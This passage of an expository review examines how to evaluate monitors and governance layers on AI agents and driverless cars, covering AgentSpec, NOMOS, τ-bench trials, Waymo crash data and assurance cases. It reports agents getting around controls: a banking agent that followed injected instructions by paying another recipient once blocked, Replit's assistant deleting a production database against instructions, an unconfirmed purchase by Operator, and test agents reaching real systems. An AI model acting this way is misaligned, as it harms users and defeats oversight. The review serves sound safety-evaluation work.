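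The arm without the governance layer should test the system that people would otherwise use. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) reports tests of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes designed to provoke policy violations. The agent violated the policy in 98.5% of episodes when its prompt omitted the policy and in 14.8% when the prompt included it. A separately trained guard model let violations through in 8.2%. The guard's measured reduction in violations is therefore about 14 times as large against the first baseline as against the second. The second is more realistic, because few companies would deploy an agent without telling it the rules.

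Evaluators can also record the component's outputs once and replay them through the layer. This holds everything else constant and suits a monitor that accepts or rejects single images. With an agent, a replay doesn't show what the agent would do after a refusal, when it may find a permitted route, give up or try the same thing again. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes a replay of agents' proposals with and without a guard. It reports missing actions, needless refusals, safe completions and executed violations separately, so that runs in which the agent did nothing are still counted.

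### Three monitors on a runway detector

The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues is a replay of this kind. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a wrong box. That happened on 20.2% of the images, so the residual hazard without any monitor was 0.202. (The detector's published recall of 78% would imply at least 0.219, so one of the two figures must be slightly off.)

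The three monitors check for unsuitable operating conditions (judged from the aircraft's position and attitude), unfamiliar inputs (unusual images) and likely errors (unusual values inside the network). The table's last column shows the safety gain that would come from rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
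|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Likely errors | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the images that caused errors, but also 39% of the images that the detector got right. Among the images they accepted, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The likely-error monitor on its own lowered the error rate to 18.1% and rejected 11% of all images, compared with 41% for all three together. The other two monitors did little better than chance.

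Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined gain is not far below the sum of the separate gains. I would not put much weight on this, since the gains from unrelated random rejections would also nearly add up.

The availability measure is somewhat unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the approach cone, where the landing aid isn't intended to work. The test set contains such images, and if the detector happens to get one right, rejecting it still counts as lost availability. Even so, Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for safety-critical use. The figure of 0.311 also leaves out whatever happens to the aircraft after a rejection.

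### How corrupted images changed the ranking

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, each at three strengths. They left out the operating-conditions monitor, which does not use the image. Each cell for a monitor shows its safety gain, then its availability cost.

| Images | Hazard without monitor | Unfamiliar-input monitor | Likely-error monitor |
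|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.202 | 0.041 / 0.150 | 0.040 / 0.066 |
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.089 / 0.311 | 0.050 / 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.281 / 0.666 | 0.080 / 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 / 0.134 | 0.062 / 0.108 |
| Medium noise | 0.600 | 0.600 / 0.400 | 0.037 / 0.146 |

On the original images, the likely-error monitor is clearly better, with the same gain for less than half the loss of availability. Under most corruptions, the unfamiliar-input monitor removes far more hazard, but often by rejecting every image, as it did in five of the 15 corrupted sets, including the one with medium noise. Dario and colleagues accept this because such images are rare in practice. That is reasonable for corrupted images, since if one image in 100 were corrupted, rejecting all of those would reduce availability by at most another 0.01. The monitor would still lose 0.150 of availability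 on ordinary images.

With medium noise, the likely-error monitor was worse than chance. It rejected 6% of the images the detector got wrong and 37% of those it got right. This is probably because the monitor checks the values behind each box the detector draws, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box.

### AgentSpec on code, robots and cars

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that an enforcement program applies to an agent. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member, the program prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a preset action or make the language model re-evaluate its action.

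To test AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky prompts, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they seemed harmless. They report that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe executions. The counts roughly support that figure if one leaves out two categories in which the agent had not written the bug that the prompt asked for. The researchers did not run the programs without AgentSpec and record the damage. They also used no harmless prompts, so the test can't show how much ordinary work the rules would block.

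The household robot test comes much closer to the ideal design. The robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category without AgentSpec, and none in any of the ten categories with it. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, a relative drop of about 7%. The published table has one percentage for each category, with no range across repeated runs.

**Driving.** AgentSpec brought a simulated car into compliance in all eight scenarios, each of which described a traffic violation or a failure to finish the journey. One rule increases the following distance when the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres. The rules and scenarios came from the same earlier project. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%.

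Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds for code, where runs averaged 25 seconds, and about 1 millisecond for robots, where runs averaged 10 seconds. Those figures exclude the time a user spends deciding whether to confirm.

AgentSpec did less well in tests by a rival team. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares it with the team's own system, Agent-C, on τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, running each task three times. With Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as the agent, AgentSpec raised the share of airline runs that obeyed the policy from 35% to 79%, and the share that also completed the task from 17% to 39%. In retail, the share that obeyed the policy rose from 38% to 84%, and the share that also completed the task rose from 26% to 37%. Compliance improved greatly in both domains, but about a fifth of the airline runs still broke a rule.

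The rival team wrote the AgentSpec rules for this test, and specialists in AgentSpec might have written better ones. Agent-C complied with the policy in every run, which its design guarantees for any rule it enforces. It completed 36% of airline tasks and 53% of retail tasks. Runs took 23% longer on average with AgentSpec than without a layer, far more than a few milliseconds per check would explain. The agent probably spent much of the extra time trying again after refusals.

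### Enforcement at a simulated airline and shop

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the most complete data comparing performance with and without a governance layer. Its system uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed rules, then checks those rules before use. The check is needed because some of the generated rules were unusable. One required the agent to authenticate the customer before taking any action, which blocked the lookups needed for authentication.

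Yu and colleagues tested the layer on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the agent. Each arm had 250 airline runs and 456 retail runs.

| | Airline, off | Airline, on | Retail, off | Retail, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes per run | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Violations per run | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
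| Runs that passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Runs that passed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In retail, the agent stayed about as active as before and broke far fewer rules. In the airline tasks, it made a third as many changes but passed more often. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, which fails the task. Blocking it gives the agent a chance to recover. The rise of 8.4 points in airline passes could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to 18.0. The rise in passes without a violation is less likely to be due to chance, with an interval from 7.2 to 24.0. Each check took microseconds.

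*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a similar effect from four hand-written checks on the airline tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini passed 29.6% of 250 runs without the checks and 42.0% with them. When the team repeated the experiment with 750 new runs in each condition, the pass rates were 30.8% and 43.1%. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the pass rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team did not repeat that test. In a small retail test, where the tools already refuse many forbidden calls, the checks brought no gain.

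*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) tested three frontier models on 164 airline and retail tasks, running each task four times with enforcement and four times without. The policy was in the prompt in both cases. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail, and airline runs took 5% longer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, the share of airline tasks passed on all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%. These results show that enforcement did little to reduce task completion, but without violation rates for both conditions, they can't show how much harm it prevented.

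Palumbo and colleagues tested a group of agents that search drug labels for side effects, with and without enforcement of a rule that agents get a supervisor's approval before reading the labels. The agents followed the rule in none of the 15 runs without enforcement and in all 15 runs with it. Every answer was correct in both conditions. Enforcement made runs take 13% longer and cost 20% more, because blocked agents had to request approval and retry.

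The choice of policy can matter more than the choice of enforcement software. In another of their tests, attackers hid instructions in the data that an agent read. Without enforcement, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. A policy that checked whether the user had asked for each action reduced the attack success rate to 0.9% and task completion to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which blocked important actions once the agent had read any untrusted text, reduced the attack success rate by only another 0.3 percentage points, to 0.6%, but reduced task completion by another 29 points, to 33.2%.

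### Passing by doing nothing

Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The pass rate rose from 22.8% without the governance layer to 46.8% with it, but the agent made only 28 database changes in the 250 runs with the layer on. Since 117 of those runs passed, at least 89 passed without changing the database.

Many of those passes may be deserved, because some customers ask for things the airline forbids and the agent should refuse. But the scoring doesn't always distinguish a correct refusal from inactivity. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 23 τ²-bench tasks on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes a similar weakness in the original τ-bench. A simple remedy would be to add a third arm in which the layer blocks every change. If that arm also passed 40% of the tasks, a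 pass rate of 47% would be much less impressive.

Benchmarks contain other errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancels two flights and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the answer key gives $1,628, which includes the cancelled flights. In an audit of five benchmarks for agents that operate computers, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the "fail" verdicts it checked were wrong. A task that no agent can pass affects both arms equally and mostly makes a real difference between them look smaller. A task that rewards inactivity is worse for this kind of experiment because it favours the arm with the layer.

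### Who decides what counts as a violation

Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of 25 rules for counting violations so that they wouldn't be scoring their layer with its own rules. They then asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge a sample of 160 changes. Its judgments agreed with the 25 rules about half the time, no better than chance.

The researchers traced 77 disagreements about the rules in the set. In 30 of them, the language model had got facts wrong. In three, the rules had missed a violation, so the researchers added two retail rules and recalculated the retail results, shown in the table above. Another 43 depended on how to read the requirement that customers confirm changes, and one remained unresolved. If a single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the airline agent's violation rate without the layer is 36.8%, not 66.3%. The layer still cuts it to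 2.6%. But in retail, the gain in runs that passed without a violation shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7, which could easily be chance.

The second judge also helped expose a mistake in both rule sets, which treated a cabin upgrade on a basic-economy ticket as forbidden although the policy permits it. The layer had wrongly refused such upgrades, and the counting rules had classed those refusals as correct. People can check violations directly, as reviewers did for the agent runs in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), but reading hundreds of transcripts is slow, and reviewers would still have to decide what a "yes" covers.

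### Small tests and rules that fit them

Most of these trials reuse the same 50 airline tasks, so extra runs provide little evidence about customers with other requests. Choosing tasks after seeing the results makes the findings even harder to generalize. Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 30 points on eight tasks with many of the violations their checks target, compared with 12.4 points on the full set.

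They also acknowledge that they tested their checks on the same tasks throughout, and that their replication changed the random seeds but not the tasks. A better test would fix the rules first and then use new tasks. Wang and colleagues came close to this by having OpenAI's o1 model write rules from 75 of the 750 risky code prompts. Those rules caught 87% of the risky programs from the remaining prompts. Some rules for the other agents were crude. One banned a robot from pouring anything, and another made a car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres.

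A governance layer can also improve results overall while containing bad rules. When Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution, they found that all 161 blocks by the cancellation check were right, but 40 of the 42 blocks by the baggage check were wrong. Evaluators can find such rules by switching off each rule in turn. Because the agent also receives an explanation when a call is blocked, the explanation may contribute to any improvement. Evaluators could separate the two effects by adding an experimental arm that gives the same explanation without blocking the call.

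### Agents that adapt

These trials compare a fixed model with and without a fixed layer, so they provide little evidence about a component that learns from its refusals. Even a fixed model can respond to a block in ways the rules do not cover. In one set of tests by Yu and colleagues, a banking agent received hidden instructions to pay an attacker. The layer blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent the money to someone the customer had paid before. The policy allows payments to known recipients, so a count of policy violations would not include these cases.

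An agent might find such routes more often if it remembered earlier refusals or was trained with the layer in place. Evaluators would therefore have to repeat both arms after each round of training, and count harmful outcomes as well as broken rules. They would also need to test agents with long-term memory on long sequences of tasks, because resetting an agent after every task would prevent it from learning from refusals, which is the behaviour they want to measure.

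## Records and incidents from deployed systems

Once a system is in service, evaluators can count its failures with real customers, roads and weather, so they no longer have to guess the operational profile (how often each condition occurs) or worry that a model has recognised a test. If the operator also records exposure, such as miles driven, evaluators can calculate failure rates.

Deployment records have no control group, though, because nobody repeats the same tasks with the governance layer switched off. Operators also keep updating the software during the period the records cover, and a failure is recorded only if someone notices and reports it. Driverless cars are the best case for studying how much these limitations matter, because US operators have to report crashes and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

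### Waymo and human drivers over 50 million miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation. Its data run from 2021 to the end of 2024, by which time the cars had covered about 50 million miles without a driver.

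The researchers spent most of their effort on counting the same kind of crash for automated vehicles and human drivers. Federal rules at the time required operators to report any physical contact, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation disengaged, or involved no real crash, along with two that had no usable description. That left 736 from all operators. They judged from each operator's description whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side, and counted "maybe" as yes. Of the 159 crashes that qualified, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

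The data for human drivers came from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas. They excluded freeways, which driverless Waymos did not yet use.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
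| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Hit another car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind by another car | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | – |

Waymo's overall rate of reportable crashes was 68% lower than for human drivers. The obvious weakness is that the researchers had to judge which incidents a reasonable person would report, but those judgements would have to be badly wrong to cancel the difference. The researchers judged 17% of the driverless cars' 372 incidents in the final sample to be reportable. At the human rate, about 203 of them, or 55%, would have been reportable.

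It is less certain that the human driving was comparable. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Mileage figures aren't broken down by speed limit, so it is unknown how much of the difference in crash rates comes from quieter streets. The results also varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. Its rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human one, but that is based on two crashes.

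Teoh and colleagues point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a system "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The comparison also cannot show how many crashes Waymo's monitors, fallback manoeuvres or remote staff prevented.

### Which severities the mileage can resolve

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers on its Safety Impact page, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences on that page. The ranges are slightly too narrow because they don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

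| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The data therefore show that serious injuries are less frequent than with human drivers, though the size of the difference is uncertain. They do not yet show this for deaths. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. A total of zero or one would be good evidence of a lower rate, but two could easily be due to chance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and considers its mileage too low to test for a difference in their rate. The mileage is close to the 275 million in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies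 only if there are no deaths.

Waymo calculates its human benchmark differently from IIHS. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, and it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes raises the benchmark by a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on the city's busiest streets instead of across the whole urban area.

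Even so, the two analyses find similar overall reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%. Waymo's figures are higher on both sides of the comparison because its definition of an injury crash is also broader. The agreement is more reassuring about the analysis than about the data, since both use mileage that Waymo supplied and crash reports that Waymo wrote.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than for human drivers over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. The newer data show the same reduction, with 15 such crashes where human drivers would have had 404. But rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

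Rear-end crashes matter for evaluating a governance layer because a needless stop can cause one. The records don't show whether this happens often. Crash rates also leave out most lost availability. When Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco power failure, the delay would have entered the crash record only if someone had hit one of the cars.

Waymo pools data from every software version since the service began, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyze. This can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version had ten times the usual rate of serious-injury crashes and drove 20 million miles. The expected number of such crashes would be about two, with an 11% chance of seeing none. The long-run average shows that Waymo's past releases were good on the whole, but the company relies on tests and a safety case to judge the next one before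 release.

### How crash reports can mislead

Crash rates for driverless car companies other than Waymo are unknown because operators have to report crashes but not miles driven, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few.

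*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated driving systems (ADS) and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. Jang used a language model to sort operators' crash descriptions into the types that federal statisticians use for human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of ADS crashes as of human crashes, under each definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much lower. The method covers every operator, but a company that crashed ten times as often with the same mix of crash types would get the same results.

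One comparison of this kind does reflect how the cars drive. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times for every time they were hit, while the ratio for human-driven cars is 1. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio overstates how safely they drive. Jang found no sign of this, since driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes and human-driven cars in 65%. That check would miss a car that braked hard but was still moving.

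Jang also documents several traps in the federal data:

- **Empty cars.** About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and its own cars' airbags inflated 95% less often than the human benchmark.
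- **Towing.** In 791 crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even after a light knock. If towing counts as a sign of severity, serious backing crashes appear ten times as common as among human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, there are none.
- **The "driverless" label.** Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "remote". An analyst who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one other.
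- **The operator's wording.** In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model, which read only the description, agreed in seven of them.

Descriptions that omit police involvement can mislead people as well as language models. Operators name a police agency in a separate field of the report, and in 46% of the cases where they did so, the description did not mention the police and the model judged the crash unreportable. Teoh and colleagues, who relied heavily on the same kind of description, found police involvement in 16% of the incidents they had judged unreportable and in only 68% of those they had judged reportable, so they made errors in both directions.

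A published mileage figure can be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The incidents come from several places, but the miles are from California alone. The human figure also counts each crash once, although a typical crash involves 1.8 vehicles. The right comparison for a fleet counts each vehicle involved, and Waymo gives that national rate as 3.3 per million miles. The paper advises caution about the comparison, partly because its incidents include near misses.

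### Why disengagements are a poor measure of safety

Before driverless services existed, the usual public measure of a self-driving car was how often it left autonomous mode during tests, which is called a disengagement. That depends on the test driver as much as the car. Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and records ten disengagements and no crashes in 10,000 miles. Another tells its drivers to wait, and records two disengagements and one crash over the same distance. Judged by disengagements, the second company looks five times better despite the crash.

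A disengagement count also leaves out dangerous behaviour the driver didn't notice. A better monitor could raise the count by handing control to the driver more often when a handover is warranted. The count is no longer available once the company removes the driver, which is when the public most needs such a measure.

Careful analysts can still use the figures to tell whether a test programme is changing. Pan and colleagues modelled the 479 Californian disengagements from 2017 to 2019. They assumed that each company's expected count in a month was its mileage times a rate, and that the rate rose or fell by a constant percentage each month. The ranges below include their correction for clustered failures.

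| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Zoox's rate was seven times as high. Before the correction, Waymo's rate appeared to be falling weakly. After the correction, the trend was indistinguishable from flat, and Pan and colleagues recommend that a programme manager with this result keep monitoring and not report progress. The correction widens the margin of error but doesn't explain the extra variation, which might come from new routes or changes in the fleet.

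The rate at which test drivers took over from Cruise's cars fell by about 80% over the two years. In 2023, one of the company's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise's driverless service ended that October. The earlier decline in takeovers was real, but nobody could have learned from it what a car would do after hitting someone.

### Agent incidents without a denominator

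Language-model agents have no equivalent of Waymo's mileage data. Pan and colleagues know of no public record that links agents' failures in the field to the number of tasks or tool calls, the software version and the policies in force. Evaluators mostly have accounts of individual incidents, often from news reports.

Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents from 2025. In one, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database, the live data that a business runs on, although its instructions forbade this. Since the deletion went through, either nothing outside the model checked the command or a check allowed it. A rule denying deletions in production would have blocked the command, provided the agent had no other route to the database.

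In the second incident, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user confirmation that its safeguard required. The model may have been left to decide when to ask, or the software outside the model may have failed to recognise a click as a purchase. The purchase alone doesn't show which fault was responsible. The first would call for enforcement that the agent cannot skip, and the second for a better rule for recognising purchases.

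Pan and colleagues discuss a third kind of case, from 2026, in which agents undergoing cybersecurity tests affected real systems outside the test. Developers had deliberately reduced or switched off the usual safeguards, so part of the governance layer was missing, and the remaining boundary had gaps. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking all network destinations except approved ones. They also recommend that monitors compare an action's target and purpose with what the test authorised, because the same attack command is legitimate against a practice machine and harmful against a real one.

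Some harmful failures involve no action that a governance layer could block. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the dispute reached a Canadian tribunal. A policy engine that checks tool calls would not have prevented the harm, because it came from the chatbot's answer.

A single incident can disprove a claim that something cannot happen, such as a purchase going through without confirmation. Engineers can also replay the incident to test whether a new rule would have caught it. But one incident doesn't show how often the failure happens. A news report that Replit's assistant deleted a database would read the same whether this happens once in 1,000 sessions or once in 10 million. Dramatic failures are also more likely to be reported than small ones, such as a refund that is $20 too high, and the number of reports can rise simply because more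 people use agents.

An operator could calculate incident rates from its own logs. Suppose a shop finds six wrong payments among 6,000 refund requests in the month before a policy change, and two among 6,000 in the month after. The observed rate fell by two-thirds, but if the true rate had stayed the same, the eight wrong payments would still split at least this favourably about 14% of the time. The shop would need several more months of data, and the agent's model would have to stay the same throughout so that the comparison measured only the policy change.

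### How quickly an operator can stop an agent

Some operators publish figures about the governance layer itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI states that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This commitment is useful because others could test it and other operators could compare their own systems with it.

The 35 seconds start when someone orders the halt. If a monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem and a person takes another five to decide, the agent has nearly 16 minutes to act, and a faster halt would barely change that. In 35 seconds, an agent that makes one tool call a second could make 35 more calls, and deleting a database may take only one. Stopping the model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a script the agent has already started or undo an email it has sent. A halt can therefore limit harm that builds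 up over time, but irreversible actions need a check before they run.

The figure also doesn't measure how often the halt works. An operator could test this with unannounced drills at random times during ordinary jobs. If 59 drills all met the limit, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of halts under those conditions would meet it too. The drills would be more informative if the operator started the clock when the agent began to misbehave and recorded what it did before it stopped.

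## Assurance cases and standards that combine the evidence

Each kind of evidence about a governed system has gaps that another kind can fill. A shop can prove that its policy engine denies every refund of $500 or more, but the proof doesn't cover a $300 refund for a $200 order. Tests on randomly chosen requests can put an upper bound on how often such overpayments happen, but only for the current model and mix of customers. If either changed and errors became more common, payment records would show it, but only after some customers had received the wrong amount.

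An assurance case connects the evidence in one argument. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) stresses that a safety case applies to a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with arrows linking claims to their context, reasoning and supporting evidence.

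### A short case for the refund agent

Suppose the shop wants to claim that at most 2 in 1,000 refund requests lead to a wrong payment, and that no single refund of $500 or more goes out without staff approval. The context is this shop's logged-in customers, who make about 200 requests a day. Staff handle 3% of requests, and the model, prompt, policies and payment tool stay as they were in testing.

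| Part | Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned component | The agent proposes a wrong refund on at most 1 in 1,000 requests | Staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen requests and found no wrong proposals | The agent recognised the test, or staff overlooked split refunds |
| Governance layer | No refund of $500 or more goes through without staff approval | A proof about the policy, a review of access rights, and payment records that match the gateway's log | The agent has another route to the payment tool, or someone left the engine in log-only mode |
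| Fallback | Staff make a wrong payment in at most 2% of their cases | Auditors rechecked 150 randomly chosen staff decisions and found no wrong payments | Staff are less careful in busy periods that the sample missed |

The agent's own errors affect at most 0.1% of requests. Staff errors add at most 2% of 3%, or 0.06%, so the total is at most 0.16%, below the limit of 0.2%. Each of the two samples supports its upper bound at 95% confidence, so the shop can have at least 90% confidence in both bounds together.

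The step from the sub-claims to the top claim also needs checking. If a sale raised the share of requests that staff handle from 3% to 10%, staff errors could add 0.2% and the total could reach 0.3%. The top claim could then be false even though all three sub-claims were true.

Engineers call a doubt that would break the argument a defeater. Split refunds are a serious defeater here, because each payment stays under $500 and so doesn't contradict the sub-claim about the governance layer. Only the check of 3,000 requests could reveal them, and only if staff compared each payment with earlier ones on the same order. The shop could repeat the check with that comparison, add a policy that limits the total refund per order, or narrow the top claim.

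### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor can express confidence in a whole case by giving each sub-claim a probability and combining them. An assessor who is 95% sure of each of the three sub-claims can be at least 85% sure that all three are true. But that figure assumes that the case is complete. If there is also a 20% chance that the case omits some way for a wrong payment to occur, confidence in the top claim could be as low as 65%.

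Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, raise the related objection that earlier confidence scores were hard to validate because they relied on subjective data. They instead calculate confidence from a model of the system that engineers can compare with measurements. Their case study is an unmanned aircraft that taxis using a camera, a vision network and a conventional steering controller.

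They had started with the vision network alone, in work first presented in 2019. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), they used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts both a value and its uncertainty from similar examples. They trained it on 600 simulated images to predict the error in the network's estimate of the distance to the centreline. On new images from the same conditions, 68% of the actual errors were within one standard deviation of the prediction, as expected for a normal distribution, but only 91% were within two, compared with an expected 95%. Errors more than two standard deviations from the prediction were therefore nearly twice as common as the method implied.

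The predicted uncertainty rose in fog and in the evening, so it could serve as a warning. But it was also high for about the first 350 images of a run in clear midday weather, and some errors there were outside the predicted range. The researchers suspect that their 600 examples included too few similar images.

An aircraft can leave the centreline even when the network estimates the distance accurately, so the later study models the whole control loop. It uses a dynamic Bayesian network, a probability model that updates its estimate as new information arrives. The model combines the camera image, a check for unusual images, the vision network's estimates and the aircraft's previous position to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline, and forecasts this probability for the next two seconds. In one simulated run, the probability was about 95%.

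The claim fails when the model gives at least a 30% chance that the aircraft is more than 2 metres off. The team tested this rule on simulated conditions that were new to both the vision network and the model. The second network was trained on different images.

| Test conditions | Violations detected: vision network / model | Safe positions accepted: vision network / model |
|---|---|---|
| First network, clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
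| First network, clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| First network, overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Second network, clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |
| Second network, overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |

In the last row, the vision network missed nearly every violation, while the model caught nearly all of them but also rejected a fifth of the safe positions. These results support the yes-or-no verdicts, but they don't show that the aircraft is within 2 metres 95% of the time when the model's estimated probability is 95%.

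Asaadi and colleagues can therefore answer part of the objection, since anyone with the data can check the model's results. They also limit the method to properties that engineers can reasonably quantify, and use a written argument for the rest. But engineers chose the 30% threshold by judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against needless stops. The property also excludes obstacles, so an aircraft heading for a parked vehicle could still have a very high probability of being near the centreline. The cell-based reliability model of Dong and colleagues has a similar limitation, because its result depends on which conditions the image collection includes.

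### Updating the case after release

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose an assurance case that changes along with the system. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures radiation. A governance layer intercepts the robot's movement commands, slows it when radiation passes one threshold, and halts it at a higher threshold until someone retrieves it.

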